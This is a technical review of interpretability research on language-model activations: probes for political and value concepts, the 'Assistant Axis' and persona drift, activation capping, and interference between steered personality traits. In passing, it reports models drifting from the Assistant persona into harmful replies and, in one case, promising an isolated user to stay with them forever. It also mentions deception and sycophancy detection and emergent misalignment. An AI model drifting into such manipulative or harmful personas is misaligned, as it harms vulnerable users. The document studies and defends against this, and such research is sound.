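The four specialised probes for Llama 3 8B stayed accurate on statements based on two outside questionnaires, while a probe trained on left against right in general became less accurate. Hu and colleagues also found that the principal components for economic equality (a left-wing idea) and civil authority (a right-wing one) had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 by layer 28. They describe this as the model separating concepts it had confused. However, left and right statements overlapped almost completely in the early layers, so the layer 8 components may have tracked something other than politics.

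### From descriptions of values to decisions

A direction for a value would be more useful if it applied to conduct as well as to definitions. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this for ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and rest, in six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. For each value, they collected short explanations of 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and they trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations.

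They then applied the probes to three kinds of text: new abstract descriptions, accounts of concrete events, and the reasoning behind decisions. One account describes children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but never mentions "curiosity". In all six models and all three kinds of text, probes generally scored higher on texts about their own value than on texts about the other nine.

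Steering along the probe directions changed how often a model judged an event relevant to the value and how often it chose the option that fitted the value. It barely changed judgements about abstract descriptions, whose average stayed near 50% at every steering strength. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract value concepts may be "stable representational anchors", but they also note that the model was already nearly certain about almost every abstract description. That near-certainty may be enough to explain the result. Steering that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99.9% only to 99.96%, and the other two tests excluded near-certain cases. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that abstract values resist steering.

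### Topic, wording or stance?

The *BACH-V* probes were trained to separate text by topic, relevant from irrelevant, so a condemnation of curiosity might score as high as praise for it. Tam's probe may also separate topics, because the parties tweet about different things. Tam used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer 18 activations into dictionary features, and five of the ten most heavily weighted matched recognisable political themes. One responded to voting rights in Democratic tweets, and another to tax enforcement, immigration and censorship in Republican ones. The probe may also rely on the members' personal styles, since Tam doesn't report a test on authors left out of training.

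Hu and colleagues include a statement from each side for every headline, so topic can't explain the separation. Wording still could, because GPT-4o worked from keywords such as "equality" and "market". Wording and content alone can account for much of a separation like this. Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on text embeddings, and it separated Democratic from Republican statements about as well as the probe on the chat model's activations.

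To distinguish a speaker's view from the text, researchers need cases where the two differ. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The sentence "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is false in both versions, but Noor believes it when she hasn't seen the swap. Many attention heads in Mistral 7B separated true sentences from false ones, while most were at chance on Noor's beliefs. A small group in the middle layers identified her beliefs with over 80% accuracy. So a model can represent a character's view separately from the facts of the story. None of the political studies above ran a comparable test, for example with an article in which a socialist quotes a conservative.

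### The persona's stance or the model's own?

Another approach keeps the text and the probe the same and changes who the model portrays. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth and morality probes on uncontroversial statements, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For contested claims that liberals tend to endorse, the truth probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one. For acts that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" across the three kinds of morality probe was 3–21% with the liberal persona and 67–97% with the conservative one. Topic and wording can't explain these changes, because the texts were identical. A uniform shift from the longer prompt can't explain them either, because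 liberal and conservative statements moved in opposite directions.

Even the angle between the liberal–conservative and good–bad directions depended on the persona. Its cosine was 0.39 with the liberal persona, −0.47 with the conservative persona and near zero with no persona. A boundary fitted under one persona may therefore classify incorrectly under another.

Probe results were more stable for settled facts. Most of Kozlowski and colleagues' probes remained accurate on ordinary statements under both personas, and *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reported a similar result with historical figures. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in each character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity in 98% of tests. Yet the probe's scores for falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through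 an ether, moved only 5% of the way from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. These falsehoods still scored higher than others on the same topics that the character would have rejected, so the persona had some influence. The two experiments also probed different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues used the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token before the reply, where the persona's upcoming answer may have more influence.

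The scores from Gilg and colleagues' preference probe also changed with the persona in some settings. They trained the probe without a persona prompt, and in Gemma it scored harmless replies 4.5 points higher than harmful ones. When the model portrayed an evil character, the probe scored harmful replies 1.2 points higher. The text-embedding probe's scores did not reverse, which makes it less likely that the words alone caused the switch. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's reply. For political statements, the scores in Qwen reversed between the Democratic and Republican prompts. In Gemma, the gap was large under the Democratic prompt and almost vanished under the Republican one.

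Without a persona prompt, the model portrays its default Assistant, so removing the prompt doesn't expose a stance that belongs to the model itself. Gilg and colleagues trained probes across several personas to look for a set of preferences underlying all of them, and found no clear sign of one.

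## Along which axes do a model's personas differ most?

*The Assistant Axis* (Christina Lu et al., January 2026) compared the default Assistant with several hundred other characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The characters differed most in how much they resembled the Assistant. Later work has reproduced the direction from other characters to the Assistant, but with a different list of characters, the largest differences were along another direction.

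### From roles to a persona space

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, ranging from gamer and consultant to ghost, oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. Under each prompt, the model being studied answered the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently. For example, one asks how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. Another 1,200 answers came from the default Assistant, with either no system prompt or one telling the model to behave as itself.

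A judge model then labelled each answer as full role-play, partial role-play or neither. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI, while in partial role-play it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers labelled neither and computed each role vector as the average middle-layer activation over all tokens of a role's remaining answers. They averaged full and partial role-play answers separately, so one role could produce both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector.

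They centred the role vectors and ran PCA on them, and they call the space that the resulting components describe persona space.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| First component | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like | role-playing to Assistant-like |
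| Second component | informal to systematic | collective to individual | collective to individual |
| Third component | solitary to relational | empathetic to blunt | passionate to robotic |

The same number of unrelated vectors would need more than 200 components to explain 70% of the variance, so the roles vary along comparatively few directions. Llama needs almost five times as many components as Gemma, though. PCA describes the space with straight axes, whereas *PersonaManifold* (2026) models it as curved.

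The components of persona space also account for some of the variance in activations when models answer ordinary chat messages. Across 18,777 such answers, they accounted for 19.4% to 33.6%, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. It is hard to judge how large this share is without knowing how much variance an equal number of directions unrelated to personas would account for.

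### Where the Assistant lies

The first component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. A role's loading is the cosine similarity between its vector and the component. These loadings correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models, so the roles fall in nearly the same order in all three.

Lu and colleagues then projected the default Assistant's average activation onto the ten largest components, scaling each so that the two most extreme roles lie at 0 and 1. On the first component, the Assistant was only 0.03 from one end. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. This is their main reason for interpreting the first component as similarity to the Assistant.

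A second analysis used 240 character traits instead of roles. Its first component runs from traits such as calm, methodical and conscientious to flippant, mercurial and bitter. This supports the same reading, although Claude helped write this list too.

The remaining components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component has swarms and hives at one end and teenagers and procrastinators at the other, and its loadings correlate at 0.89 between the two models. Gemma's second component correlates below 0.61 with theirs. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and neither resembles Gemma's. The names of these components are tentative, because Lu and colleagues didn't test the components by steering.

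Part of the difference between Gemma and the other models may come from a labelling error. The main text lists the same roles for Gemma that an appendix lists for its base model, the version before instruction training. For the instruction-tuned model, the appendix gives a third component that runs from roles such as purist and avatar to ones such as procrastinator and fool. Each of these four roles also appears at the matching end of the second component in Qwen or Llama. If the appendix is right, Gemma may have a similar component that ranks third rather than second.

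### The Assistant Axis

Having found the Assistant at one end of the first component, Lu and colleagues defined a direction that leads to it directly:

Assistant Axis = (default Assistant's mean activation) − (mean of the full role-play vectors)

The axis from the average role to the Assistant needn't be the first principal component. Suppose three roles lie at (−5, 0), (0, 0) and (5, 0), and the Assistant lies at (0, 3). The roles differ only horizontally, so the first component is horizontal. The axis runs from the roles' average, (0, 0), to (0, 3), so it is vertical and its cosine with the first component is 0.

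In the three models, the cosine between the axis and the first component was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. That is far above chance, but a cosine of 0.71 means the two are 45 degrees apart, so only half of the axis's squared length lies along the component. In a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, the default Assistant didn't lie at either end of the first component. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis from the difference of means, which points towards the Assistant by construction.

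### Steering away from the Assistant

One test of whether the axis affects behaviour used 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually played these roles while still identifying as AI. The questions were about identity, for example "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" As steering moved the activations away from the Assistant, all three models stopped identifying as AI more often. In the role of an economist, Qwen's answers no longer named Alibaba as its developer and gave São Paulo as its birthplace.

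When the models were steered away from the Assistant, Qwen mostly invented human biographies, Gemma produced nonhuman identities more often, and Llama produced both about equally often. Stronger steering tended to make the answers mystical and theatrical. Steering Qwen along the first principal component instead produced more human biographies and fewer mystical answers, so the character depends partly on the exact vector. Steering towards the Assistant made the models harder to manipulate through harmful personas.

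### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant in a conversation that doesn't ask the model to play a role. Lu and colleagues had three other models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas, and projected every reply onto the axis. The replies stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. Help with writing caused little drift, except in Gemma.

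The model's position on the axis depended more on the user's most recent message than on a gradual build-up over the conversation. A text embedding of that message accounted for 53–77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, and demands that the model describe its own experience, moved it further away. The users were language models, so conversations with people may follow a different pattern.

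Distance from the Assistant predicts harmful replies only moderately well. In another experiment, the model played a role in its first answer and then received an unrelated harmful question. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful replies at 0.39 to 0.52 (15–27% of the variance). Answers near the Assistant end rarely led to harmful replies. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

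### Activation capping

Ordinary steering pushes every activation by the same amount, including those that are already close to the Assistant. Activation capping changes only the activations whose projection onto the axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1. For example, let v = (0.8, 0.6) and τ = 3. The activation (5, 0) has a projection of 4, so the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. The activation (1, 2) has a projection of 2, so the minimum is −1. The formula adds v, which gives (1.8, 2.6) and raises the projection to 3.

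Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 answers and tried several percentiles as thresholds. The 25th percentile worked best. It is close to the default Assistant's average, so many activations in ordinary answers must fall below it too. Capping a single layer had little effect, and the best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers on 1,100 test prompts fell by nearly 60%. The combined score on four benchmarks, covering instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, did not fall. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the settings. They also replayed a few long conversations with the cap. In one, Qwen's uncapped replies had included a promise to be with an increasingly isolated user forever, while its capped replies suggested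 contact with other people. Capping along the first principal component instead reduced harmful answers less.

### How much depends on the list of roles

The components depend on which roles are on the list. A list with many ghosts and many consultants will produce a large component separating the two, whatever else the model can represent. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete, but take the small number of components as evidence that the list covers the most important differences. This is weak evidence, because a narrow list would also produce few components.

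Using separate vectors for partial and full role-play may also have favoured their result. There were 275 roles but 377 vectors for Llama and 463 for Qwen, so at least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen must have contributed two vectors each. A role's two vectors differ in whether the model still presented itself as an AI, which built differences in similarity to the Assistant into the data. Repeating the PCA with only the full role-play vectors would show how much this matters.

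*The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a different list of roles. It kept the 240 questions but used 75 other roles at five social levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to figures such as the president of the World Bank. At the middle layer of Qwen 3 32B, the first component accounted for 46% of the variance and had a cosine of 0.98 with the direction from small-scale to large-scale roles. The default Assistant was no longer at an extreme. It lay nearest the middle level in three of the four models tested, and one level higher in Llama 3.1 8B. In the two 8B models, the social-scale direction had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis.

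Qin and colleagues chose their roles to differ in scale, so it isn't surprising that scale is the largest difference between them. Their result shows that similarity to the Assistant isn't the largest difference in every varied set of personas, though it can still be important. Some researchers choose personas to suit a purpose. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) applies the same centring and PCA to deceptive, sycophantic and honest personas to obtain coordinates for detecting deception and sycophancy.

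Different sets of concepts also yield different components. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) analysed 385 trait directions and found that one component, related to intellectual competence, explained 37% of the variance and another, related to warmth, explained 22%. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) describes the first component of its personas as the degree to which a persona constrains behaviour. These components may be more similar than their names. A calm, methodical Assistant also seems competent, so an "Assistant-like" component and a "competent" one could point in similar directions. Comparing the vectors within one model would show whether they do.

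Part of a role vector may come from the wording of the answers rather than the role, since consultants and ghosts write very different prose and the vectors average over all of it. Qin and colleagues had the models read identical text under different role prompts, and the roles kept nearly the same order along the social-scale direction. But a related experiment also controlled for emotion and formality. In it, social scale explained 94% of the variance in Qwen and 74% in Llama at the end of the role prompt, but only 4% and 15% during the identical text. In the same test, the Assistant Axis might keep its direction but shrink considerably.

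### A stable axis in English

The axis depends much less on the choice of roles than the first component does. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis for Qwen 3 32B from a random sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. The result had a cosine of 0.964 with the published axis, about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs. Much of this stability comes from averaging, which largely cancels out the peculiarities of individual roles. But the sample came from the original list, so a list with a different balance of roles could still give a different axis.

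When Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages, the axis changed a great deal. Its cosine with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If Swahili and English shared one true axis, noise of that size would still leave a cosine of about 0.93 between them, so sampling noise can't explain the 0.378. Languages with more text on the web tended to match English more closely, though Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of 0.621.

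Poor translations may have contributed to the differences, since a language model produced them and no human checked them. But in all 30 non-English languages, the default Assistant's average projection fell below the threshold calibrated on English, so the cap would alter the model's normal state in each of them.

### Origins in pre-training

Lu and colleagues also tested whether persona space exists before instruction training or is created by it. They gave the base version of Gemma the answers that the instruction-tuned version had written, recorded its activations and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned model, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first component. The two models' vectors for the same role had cosine similarities above 0.99, though this figure is less informative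 if the vectors weren't centred first.

The base model only processed these answers and didn't generate them. The comparison therefore shows that the directions separating an Assistant's prose from a bard's already exist after pre-training, but not that the base model would portray the same characters or default to the Assistant.

Steering gives stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from instruction-tuned models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Both models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose. They also claimed more agreeable traits, such as friendliness and kindness. So the axis already has a related meaning in the base models, where it is associated with helpful humans. Lu and colleagues suggest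 that later training adds other associations, including being an AI.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar continuity for single traits. Vectors they extracted early in the pre-training of OLMo-3 could still steer the finished model. But later training can reshape the space. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that personas in a Qwen 3 model varied along fewer directions at the final layer after fine-tuning on insecure code.

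### Do other personas replace the Assistant?

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma 3 4B's activations into dictionary features. They compared the model as the default Assistant, as four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of stories about other characters. Their findings differed from what an axis with the Assistant at one end and role-playing at the other suggests, which is that a model becomes less of an Assistant as it becomes more of a pirate.

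Many features associated with the Assistant stayed active in the personas. For example, one that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. Nearly all features of this kind were almost inactive in stories. The personas seemed to add features to the Assistant rather than replace it. Danilov and colleagues link two of the added features to what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character instead of describing how it would play one. One of these was active in 4% of the default Assistant's samples and in 45% to 100% of the personas' samples, depending on the persona. Suppressing that feature brought back the Assistant's usual way of speaking.

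Another interpretation of the axis is that its "Assistant" end mostly marks a lack of immersion. Subtracting the average persona from the Assistant cancels whatever the two have in common, so if personas consist of an Assistant core plus immersion, the core largely disappears from the difference. This interpretation could also explain why emotional conversations cause drift. In the default Assistant, the immersion feature was most often active when users expressed stress (23% of samples) or anger (16%), and in some of these cases the model began to write theatrically, with stage directions.

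Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings in Llama 3.1 8B, although immersion built up over several turns in Llama and appeared at once in Gemma. Both models are much smaller than those in which Lu and colleagues measured the axis, and four personas are a small sample. A more direct test would check whether the same features account for the axis in a larger model, across all 275 roles.

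## What do the directions share, and are they otherwise independent?

The difference between two average activations doesn't show how much they have in common. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, include the common part explicitly in a simple model of an activation:

x = b + cᵢ + noise

The vector b is the same for every concept, cᵢ is specific to concept i, and the noise differs from text to text. cᵢ has a minus sign for a text that expresses the opposite of the concept.

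For example, let b = (2, 0, 0), c₁ = (0, 1, 0) and c₂ = (0, 0, 1), which are all perpendicular. The average activations for the two concepts are b + c₁ = (2, 1, 0) and b + c₂ = (2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 4 and both have length √5, so their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8. Subtracting b from both leaves c₁ and c₂, whose cosine is 0.

Noise lowers the cosines between individual texts. If the noise in each text has length 2 and points in a random direction, a text's squared length rises from 5 to about 9, and the typical cosine between texts about different concepts falls from 0.8 to 4/9, or about 0.44.

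### What Im and Li measured

Im and Li tested the model on Llama 2 7B, using ten randomly chosen personas from the Anthropic Persona dataset. For each statement, they used the dataset's yes-or-no question as the prompt and recorded the last layer's activation at the end of it. For each pair of personas, they then averaged the cosines between the activations for one persona's statements and those for the other's. These averages were high, but after they subtracted the mean embedding, the averages for different personas fell to nearly zero. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, the 2025 version of the paper, reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. Both versions show the averages as heat maps.

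The shared component b may come from the prompt format rather than from anything about personas. Every prompt had the same wording around the statement, and the activations were measured when the model was about to answer yes or no. Activations after the last layer mainly determine the next token, so they should be similar whenever the likely next tokens are the same. Running unrelated yes-or-no questions through the same template would show how much of b comes from the format.

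This b also cancels out of most of the directions described so far, because the difference of means for one trait is (b + c) − (b − c) = 2c. If trait vectors computed this way still overlap, they must share something other than b. Later sections describe two candidates: a moral component that many values have in common and a core common to misaligned personas.

### How much of the result is arithmetic

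Im and Li couldn't observe b directly, so they used the mean embedding in its place. The mean also contains the average of the cᵢ, and subtracting it forces a particular result. Suppose K vectors of length L have been centred on their own mean, so that they add up to zero. Then the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = |v₁ + … + v_K|² = K·L² + K(K − 1)·(average dot product of a pair)

The average dot product is therefore −L²/(K − 1), and the average cosine is −1/(K − 1). This holds for any centred vectors of equal length. The average cosine is −1 for two concepts, −0.11 for ten, and −0.007 for all 135 personas in the dataset. An average cosine near zero after centring is therefore not evidence that personas are independent.

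Individual pairs are more informative than the average. If five of ten centred vectors point one way and the other five point exactly the opposite way, 20 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of −1, so the average is −5/45, or about −0.11. Ten vectors spread out as evenly as possible have the same average, but every pair is at about −0.11. Im and Li's heat maps show individual pairs, and the cells for different personas were close to zero, which rules out an arrangement as extreme as the two opposing groups.

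It doesn't rule out moderate overlap, because they averaged cosines between single statements instead of comparing each persona's mean. In the example with noise of length 2, removing b leaves a statement with a squared length of about 5, of which the concept contributes only 1. If c₁ and c₂ had a cosine of 0.5, the average cosine between their statements would be 0.5/5 = 0.1, which would look close to zero on a heat map. Including statements from both sides of each persona would hide even more of the overlap, because positive and negative cosines would cancel.

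We can check how sensitive the measure is with three personas from the dataset: wanting no human oversight sometimes, wanting independence from human oversight, and wanting to replace human oversight. Their directions should overlap clearly. If their cells are also near zero, the measure can't detect overlap of that size.

Im and Li's theory of how DPO generalises, which a later section examines, requires concepts to be perpendicular. The heat maps give reasonable support for this, but they are much weaker evidence that a model represents, say, agreeableness and conscientiousness independently.

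### Does independence depend on the list of traits?

Some of the overlap between trait vectors depends on which traits a researcher chooses. Psychologists developed the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) by looking for a few broad dimensions that summarise how people differ. A researcher's own list for a steering project may contain near-synonyms, such as "kind" and "caring", whose vectors are bound to be similar.

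*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compared three sets of traits in three model families. The vectors for the Big Five and for the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test, reached 97–99% of full effective rank, while those for an ad hoc list of traits reached 85%.

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a set of vectors really covers. The usual definition starts from the singular values of the set, which describe how far the vectors extend along each of the perpendicular axes that best fit them. Dividing each singular value by their total gives fractions p₁, p₂ and so on, and

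effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Five perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 5, and five identical ones have an effective rank of 1. The percentage is the effective rank divided by the number of vectors.

Vectors can overlap a fair amount and still have an effective rank close to the maximum. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.5 have singular values of 1.22 and 0.71, which gives an effective rank of 1.93, or 96%. Five vectors reach 97% if every pair has a cosine of 0.3. Some researchers square the singular values first, and then 97% corresponds to cosines of only about 0.13. With either version, 97–99% means that no trait is redundant, but the vectors may still be further from perpendicular than random ones.

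### Evidence for and against independent traits

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PERSONA* that Big Five vectors are roughly perpendicular and that engineers can add and subtract them to compose a personality. They used Chen and colleagues' persona-vector procedure to compute ten vectors, one for each end of each trait. Opposite ends, such as "outgoing" and "solitary", had strongly negative cosines. Some vectors for different traits overlapped. For example, "nervous" and "careless" had a positive cosine, which the researchers attribute to texts that describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy.

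In their main test of independence, they steered Qwen2.5 7B with two vectors at once, keeping the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varying the compassionate vector from −1 to 2 times its normal strength. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while the extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. The results at the four neighbouring layers were similar.

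The side effect on extraversion is small, but so was the intended effect on agreeableness. The model already scored 91 for agreeableness without the compassionate vector, so it had little room to become more agreeable. The change in extraversion was about a seventh of the change in agreeableness, and it went in the same direction at all five layers. Extraversion was also already high, because the outgoing vector had raised it from about 45 to 85. The compassionate vector might have changed it more from a lower starting point. Agreeableness and extraversion are also only one of the ten possible pairs of Big Five traits.

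Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested all five traits and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed directions with the method from Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, which takes the difference of means at the last token in many layers and combines the results into one direction per trait. The 2025 paper reports that the five traits "occupy a low-rank shared subspace", but any five vectors span at most five dimensions, whatever the model.

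At least one pair of these directions in Llama 3 8B had a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value. This doesn't necessarily contradict the workshop result. If one pair of Big Five vectors has a cosine of 0.5 and the rest are perpendicular, the effective rank is 99% of its maximum by the usual definition, or 95% if the singular values are squared. The two studies may also have measured different vectors, since the direction found for a single trait can vary a lot with the procedure used.

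The angles may also depend on the active persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputed trait vectors while models played various characters, and found that the vector for a trait such as assertiveness differed between characters. Two trait vectors that are nearly perpendicular in the default Assistant could therefore overlap in another persona. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) computes a new direction for each combination of traits instead of assuming that the single-trait vectors can be added. It then measures how much of the new direction the single-trait vectors explain.

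### Making directions perpendicular

If overlap between vectors caused the side effects of steering, removing the overlap should remove them. Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation does this one vector at a time. Suppose the direction for openness is u = (1, 0) and the one for agreeableness is v = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. The method leaves u alone and subtracts from v its projection onto u:

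v − 0.6u = (0, 0.8)

Rescaling this to length 1 gives (0, 1), which is perpendicular to u. The order matters, because starting with v would leave agreeableness unchanged and change openness to (0.8, −0.6).

A soft version removes only part of the overlap. Subtracting half the projection gives v − 0.3u = (0.3, 0.8), whose cosine with u is 0.35. Symmetric orthonormalisation removes all of the overlap by changing both vectors equally. It rotates u and v away from each other by 18 degrees each, to (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95).

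Bhandari and colleagues compared the original directions with five modified sets in Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B. They steered each model towards and away from a trait while it answered a Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table gives the difference in score between steering towards the trait and steering away from it, which can be at most 4. The first number in each cell is the effect on the intended trait, and the second is the largest effect on any other trait.

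| Steered trait | Llama, original | Llama, perpendicular | Ministral, original | Ministral, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1; neuroticism −3.5 | 2.9; neuroticism −3.0 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.1; agreeableness 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9; neuroticism −2.9 | 2.9; agreeableness 2.6 | 2.2; neuroticism −2.0 | 2.4; agreeableness 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0; neuroticism −3.1 | 3.0; neuroticism −2.5 | 3.1; agreeableness 3.3 | 3.3; agreeableness 3.0 |
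| Agreeableness | 3.3; conscientiousness 2.8 | 3.7; neuroticism −3.1 | 2.7; neuroticism −3.3 | 2.8; neuroticism −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1; agreeableness −3.1 | 3.2; agreeableness −3.1 | 0.7; extraversion −1.2 | 0.1; extraversion −1.1 |

The "perpendicular" columns show results for symmetric orthonormalisation, which brought every cosine in Llama below 0.00000001. On average, the largest side effect fell by only 7% in Llama and 15% in Ministral. Even these small reductions could be noise, because the questionnaire has eight to ten questions per trait. The largest side effect alone somewhat exaggerates the problem, but the average over all 20 side effects in Llama was still 2.2 with perpendicular directions, compared with 3.1 for the intended traits.

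Steering Llama towards conscientiousness or extraversion with the Gram–Schmidt vectors moved the trait the wrong way, by about 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the method processes the traits, but a sign flip in the software is more likely. Gram–Schmidt works by subtracting projections, which can't reverse a vector, yet their diagnostics show that at least one direction came out exactly reversed. Some software routines for this calculation flip signs arbitrarily.

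They also report that answers were less fluent with the modified directions, and conclude that orthogonalisation removes shared components that the model needs for fluent writing. For example, Llama's fluency score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 with several of the methods when it was steered towards openness. The conclusion is doubtful because fluency fell for every trait under every method, including methods that left at least one direction essentially unchanged. The original scores come from the 2025 paper, and something else probably differed between the two experiments.

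The workshop study also found that Gram–Schmidt removed the overlap but barely changed behaviour. This is unsurprising for the Big Five and Myers–Briggs vectors, which were already almost perpendicular and so hardly moved. Only the ad hoc list, at 85%, was a real test of whether removing overlap changes behaviour.

### Why side effects remain

One reason is that making vectors perpendicular to one another doesn't remove a direction they all share. In the two-vector example, the shared direction lies halfway between u and v, along (0.89, 0.45), and both vectors have a projection of 0.89 onto it. After symmetric orthonormalisation, the projections are still 0.71, because the new vectors are perpendicular and each lies 45 degrees from the shared direction. If this shared direction made the model more pleasant, steering with either new vector would still do so.

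If K perpendicular vectors of length 1 span a space that contains the shared direction, the squares of their projections onto it add up to 1. With five traits, the typical projection is therefore 1/√5, or about 0.45. Removing a shared direction requires subtracting it from every vector, and none of the five methods does this.

The side effects of steering Llama fit this explanation fairly well. With the perpendicular vectors, steering towards openness raised conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lowered neuroticism. Steering towards neuroticism did the reverse. Bhandari and colleagues describe such changes as movement along a "broader social axis". Some effects didn't fit this pattern. For example, steering towards conscientiousness made the model less extraverted.

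But a shared direction probably can't explain all of the side effects. If every pair of the five original vectors had a cosine of 0.5, orthonormalisation would reduce their projections onto the shared direction from 0.77 to 0.45. This drop of about 40% is much larger than the observed drop in side effects. Very strong steering may account for some of the difference. The intended traits moved by about 3 points out of a possible 4, so many scores must have been close to the ends of the scale, where weaker steering can produce the same score.

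Later layers can also combine directions that are perpendicular at the layer being steered. Suppose a later layer computes a "warmth" value of max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 3) from the two coordinates of an activation. At (1, 1), warmth is 0, and adding 3 to either coordinate raises it to 2, even though the two changes are perpendicular. At (−4, 1), adding 3 to either coordinate leaves warmth at 0. Because the effects depend on the starting activation, no single set of adjusted vectors would keep them separate for every text.

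Correlations in ordinary writing have a similar effect. Friendly characters in stories and conversations also tend to be calm, so texts chosen for high agreeableness will often be low in neuroticism, and vectors derived from those texts can mix the two traits. The traits can also become mixed as the model writes. Once a steered model has produced a warm opening sentence, it predicts what usually follows such a sentence, which is rarely anxious text. Steering that affected only agreeableness at first could therefore make the whole answer calmer.

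Finally, the judge may confuse the traits. People who like someone tend to rate them well on everything, and a language model may do the same. The fractions in the published averages suggest that GPT-4o-mini scored all five traits from answers to the questions about the steered trait. It would then have judged neuroticism, for example, from answers about curiosity, which offer little evidence of it beyond their general tone. Feng and colleagues compared their own judge, GPT-4.1-mini, with three human experts on 200 answers and found an average correlation of 0.91. But they compared scores only for the trait being steered, so a judge that confused compassion with calmness could still have done well.

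Experiments could separate these explanations. If the steered model read a fixed text, its own words could not spread the effect, and measurements at later layers would then show whether the directions mix inside the network. Human raters who each score one trait, without knowing which trait was steered, would reduce the judge's contribution.

### Are personality and reasoning separate?

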